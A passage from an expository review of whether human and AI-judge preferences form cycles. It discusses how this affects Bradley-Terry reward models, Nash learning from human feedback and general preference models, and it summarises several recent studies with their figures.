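None of these figures measures how often cycles occur among human annotators. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but they do not report how often. Other papers that propose replacements for the Bradley-Terry model cite Tversky's experiments with gambles. Those experiments concern individuals, and psychologists still dispute how to interpret them.

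Many data sets cannot show how often preferences form cycles. If annotators see only two responses to each prompt, no cycle can appear. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, two jokes compared with the same third joke would be compared with each other only about once in 290 cases. Each pair also has just five ratings, so some apparent cycles would be due to chance.

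Better evidence shows that groups of people disagree in ways a single score hides. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores, to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored law-abiding people of high status at their expense. The remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Such disagreement can produce cycles but doesn't have to, and the researchers did not report how many it produced.

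### AI judges in place of annotators

Developers also use language models to choose between responses, which costs less than paying people. A single AI judge avoids disagreement between annotators but may not be consistent itself. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ranking of competing language models depended on the baseline against which a judge compared them. A cycle in the judge's preferences can cause this. If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, then comparing everything with B ranks A above C, although the judge picks C when comparing the two directly.

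To test for inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the larger American city and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. For every set of three items, ordered by average win rate, the researchers measured the shortfall from strong transitivity:

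$$\max\big(\max[P(A \succ B),\,P(B \succ C)] - P(A \succ C),\ 0\big)$$

They compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated data sets. In the simulations, the choice probability depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates, so any shortfall came from chance.

Language models can also favour whichever option comes first, or react to small changes in wording. The researchers therefore used four versions of each prompt, showed every pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters. They repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The table gives the median excess over the simulations for four of the models, in percentage points.

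| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |

The violations remained statistically significant in every combination, though the paper gives the level as *p* < 0.01 in the main text and *p* ≤ 0.05 in the table. Neither the wording nor the order of the options explains them. But their size varies greatly, and Qwen's excess for city populations is too small to matter in practice.

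Chawla and colleagues test for strong transitivity, which a chooser with one fixed order can violate if some pairs are easier to compare than others. They therefore go too far in concluding that no single ordering can explain the choices. Some of the violations are cycles, however. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

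The researchers attribute the excess shortfalls to each model switching between several consistent orderings, which makes its answers resemble those of a group of annotators. A mixture model that allows several orderings often predicted new comparisons better than a single Bradley-Terry model, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. But switching cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixture model found only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and for OLMo on half-lives, where the excess shortfalls were 3.3 and 7.7 percentage points respectively.

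Several orderings also do not always reflect several sets of values. When ranking US cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its components and 41st in the largest one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so the differing ranks reflect confusion about a fact.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering on moral dilemmas resembled that of the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Replacing human annotators with this judge would remove much of the disagreement from the data by leaving out the 26% who held nearly the opposite view.

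### Gambles for language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave Tversky-style gambles to 20 open-weight models. They used five sets of five gambles, each in six formats, for 30 tests per model. They read the probability that the model assigned to each option directly instead of sampling answers, which removes the sampling error that complicates tests on people. They then averaged these probabilities over both orders of the options. A model passed a test only if all ten triples in a set of five gambles satisfied the condition being tested.

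At the standard temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), models passed about 74% of the tests for weak transitivity and 89% for the random-ranking inequality. Writing the chance of winning as a percentage instead of a fraction raised these rates by 8 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Raising the temperature also helped models pass the random-ranking tests, but Song and colleagues attribute this to probabilities moving towards one half, which satisfies the inequality whatever the model's preferences.

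Models trained to follow instructions did better than base models on weak transitivity (24.4 passes out of 30 compared with 19.9) but worse on the random-ranking inequality (24.9 compared with 28.5). This is probably because they choose more decisively, and the inequality is harder to satisfy when preferences are strong.

Almost no model passed two stricter tests, which use thresholds of 75% and 90%. Each requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least that often, A also beats C at least that often. As the tests are written, a model with no preferences that strong would pass automatically, so the near-zero pass rates suggest that the researchers also counted weak preferences as failures.

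In a further experiment, 12 models were shown their ten most recent choices before each new one. Their average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the random-ranking inequality. If the same happens with text, a judge that compares many responses in one conversation may be less consistent than one that starts a new conversation for each comparison.

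Of the cycles that models produced, 222 followed the direction that Tversky predicted for people and 108 went the other way. One model, Qwen 3 30B, accounted for 54 of the 222. Song and colleagues add that violations are far more common among models than among human respondents, but this depends on which human violations are counted. About 11% of the models' tests broke the random-ranking inequality. The share among Regenwetter and colleagues' students was lower if only significant violations are counted, but higher if all violations are. Neither comparison is fair, because only the students' figures include sampling error.

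Both studies show that replacing human annotators with an AI judge does not guarantee data that fit a single score. They measured the choices of language models, so they are not evidence about whether people's preferences are transitive.

### Nash learning

One response to cycles is to learn the probability that one response beats another and never convert it into a score. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two language models. Each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution π is the von Neumann winner from the section on dueling bandits, which no opponent beats more than half the time:

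$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For the three annotators, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. This mixture wins half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas always giving A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

Nash learning can return a single response, rather than a mixture, even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so Nash learning always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others. Under their random-ranking models, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses.

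*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Bradley-Terry scores used in RLHF rank responses by their Borda score, which is equivalent to their average win rate. In the earlier example, where option 1 beats both rivals 55% of the time and option 2 always beats option 3, RLHF would choose option 2 and Nash learning would choose option 1.

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it often gives a mixture of responses. Kim and colleagues object that it does not guarantee this. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other, both methods always give the first, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them always give the second.

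Choosing each response with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first would avoid this, but pairwise data may not reveal those shares. Suppose half of one population ranks the responses ABC and half ranks them CBA, while in another population half ranks them BAC and half CAB. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks B first, while half of the second does. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which shares are consistent with the pairwise data and choose a policy based on those. For the three annotators, only one set of shares is possible. Anyone who ranks A first must prefer it to C, and only a third of the annotators do, so at most a third rank A first. The same limit applies to B and C, and the three shares must add up to 1, so each is exactly a third.

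### General preference models

A language model that reads two responses together can predict any pattern of preferences, but comparing *K* responses this way takes a number of calculations proportional to *K*². Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that processes each response once, as a Bradley-Terry model does. It gives each response an even number of coordinates instead of one score. With two coordinates, (*a*, *b*), the log-odds that response *i* beats response *j* are

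$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, as it should. If *b* is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

This formula can represent the three annotators' preferences exactly if A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on a circle with a radius of about 0.89. The log-odds of preferring each response to the next, including C to A, are then 0.69, which is a probability of 67%.

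Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on artificial cycles that they built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each response a single score cannot do much better than that, because it gets at least one comparison wrong in every cycle of three. Since the cycles were artificial, the test shows what each model can represent but doesn't show what people prefer.

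Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the general preference model can make it impossible for any response to beat every member of a cycle. On a circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so no fourth response can beat A, B and C, which surround the centre. More coordinates can help in this case, but for any fixed number of coordinates, the problem remains for some cycles. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model adds a Bradley-Terry score to the formula, so a response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle.

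The table compares the accuracy of the three kinds of model on two benchmarks for reward models, RewardBench and the harder RewardBench 2. Where the researchers tried several numbers of coordinates, it shows the best result.

| Benchmark and underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
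| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The only large gain is on the older benchmark with the smaller language model. The benchmarks also have designated correct responses, so higher accuracy is not evidence that human preferences are cyclic. On questions with several equally good answers, the result Huang and colleagues emphasise, the hybrid model with Llama scored 74.5% against 73.5% for both rivals, a difference of one correct answer in 102.

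The hybrid model does not separate the two kinds of preference cleanly either. The theory requires the coordinates in its cyclic part to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

### Effects on the trained language model

Zhang and colleagues also used each kind of preference model to train Llama-3-8B and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. Training with the general preference model led to a higher win rate than training with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But it also produced longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, Bradley-Terry did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

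Some of this training used self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which approximates the Nash solution by comparing a model's responses with one another. Three rounds of SPPO with a small Bradley-Terry model raised the win rate from 23% to 42%. This improvement cannot come from representing cyclic preferences, because a Bradley-Terry model has none. The experiment also did not compare SPPO with ordinary RLHF.

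Huang and colleagues report larger gains from combining their hybrid model with a version of SPPO that emphasises the single score early in training and gives the cyclic part more weight later. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the language model trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley-Terry and SPPO. The combination changes both the preference model and the training method, so the difference cannot be attributed to cycles alone. Here too, GPT models judged the comparisons.

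### Keeping Bradley-Terry as an approximation

There is still a reasonable case for the simpler Bradley-Terry model. With the larger language model, it matched the general preference model on RewardBench 2 and usually did better after the correction for length. A single score also makes it easy to rank many responses. If most sets of responses contain no cycle, occasional wrong predictions may be a smaller drawback than the added complexity of another model.

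Kim and colleagues show that when the data cover all pairs equally, the scores rank responses by average win rate even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. Average win rate is a meaningful summary of a group's opinions, though it can hide the views of a large minority and differ from the majority's choice.

The argument is weaker when many pairs are missing, as with the model that predicted 80% for A over C when the true figure was 33%. Developers could check for such errors by taking a sample of prompts, with three responses to each, and asking the same annotators to compare every pair of responses. They could then fit the model to two of the pairs and see how well it predicts the third.
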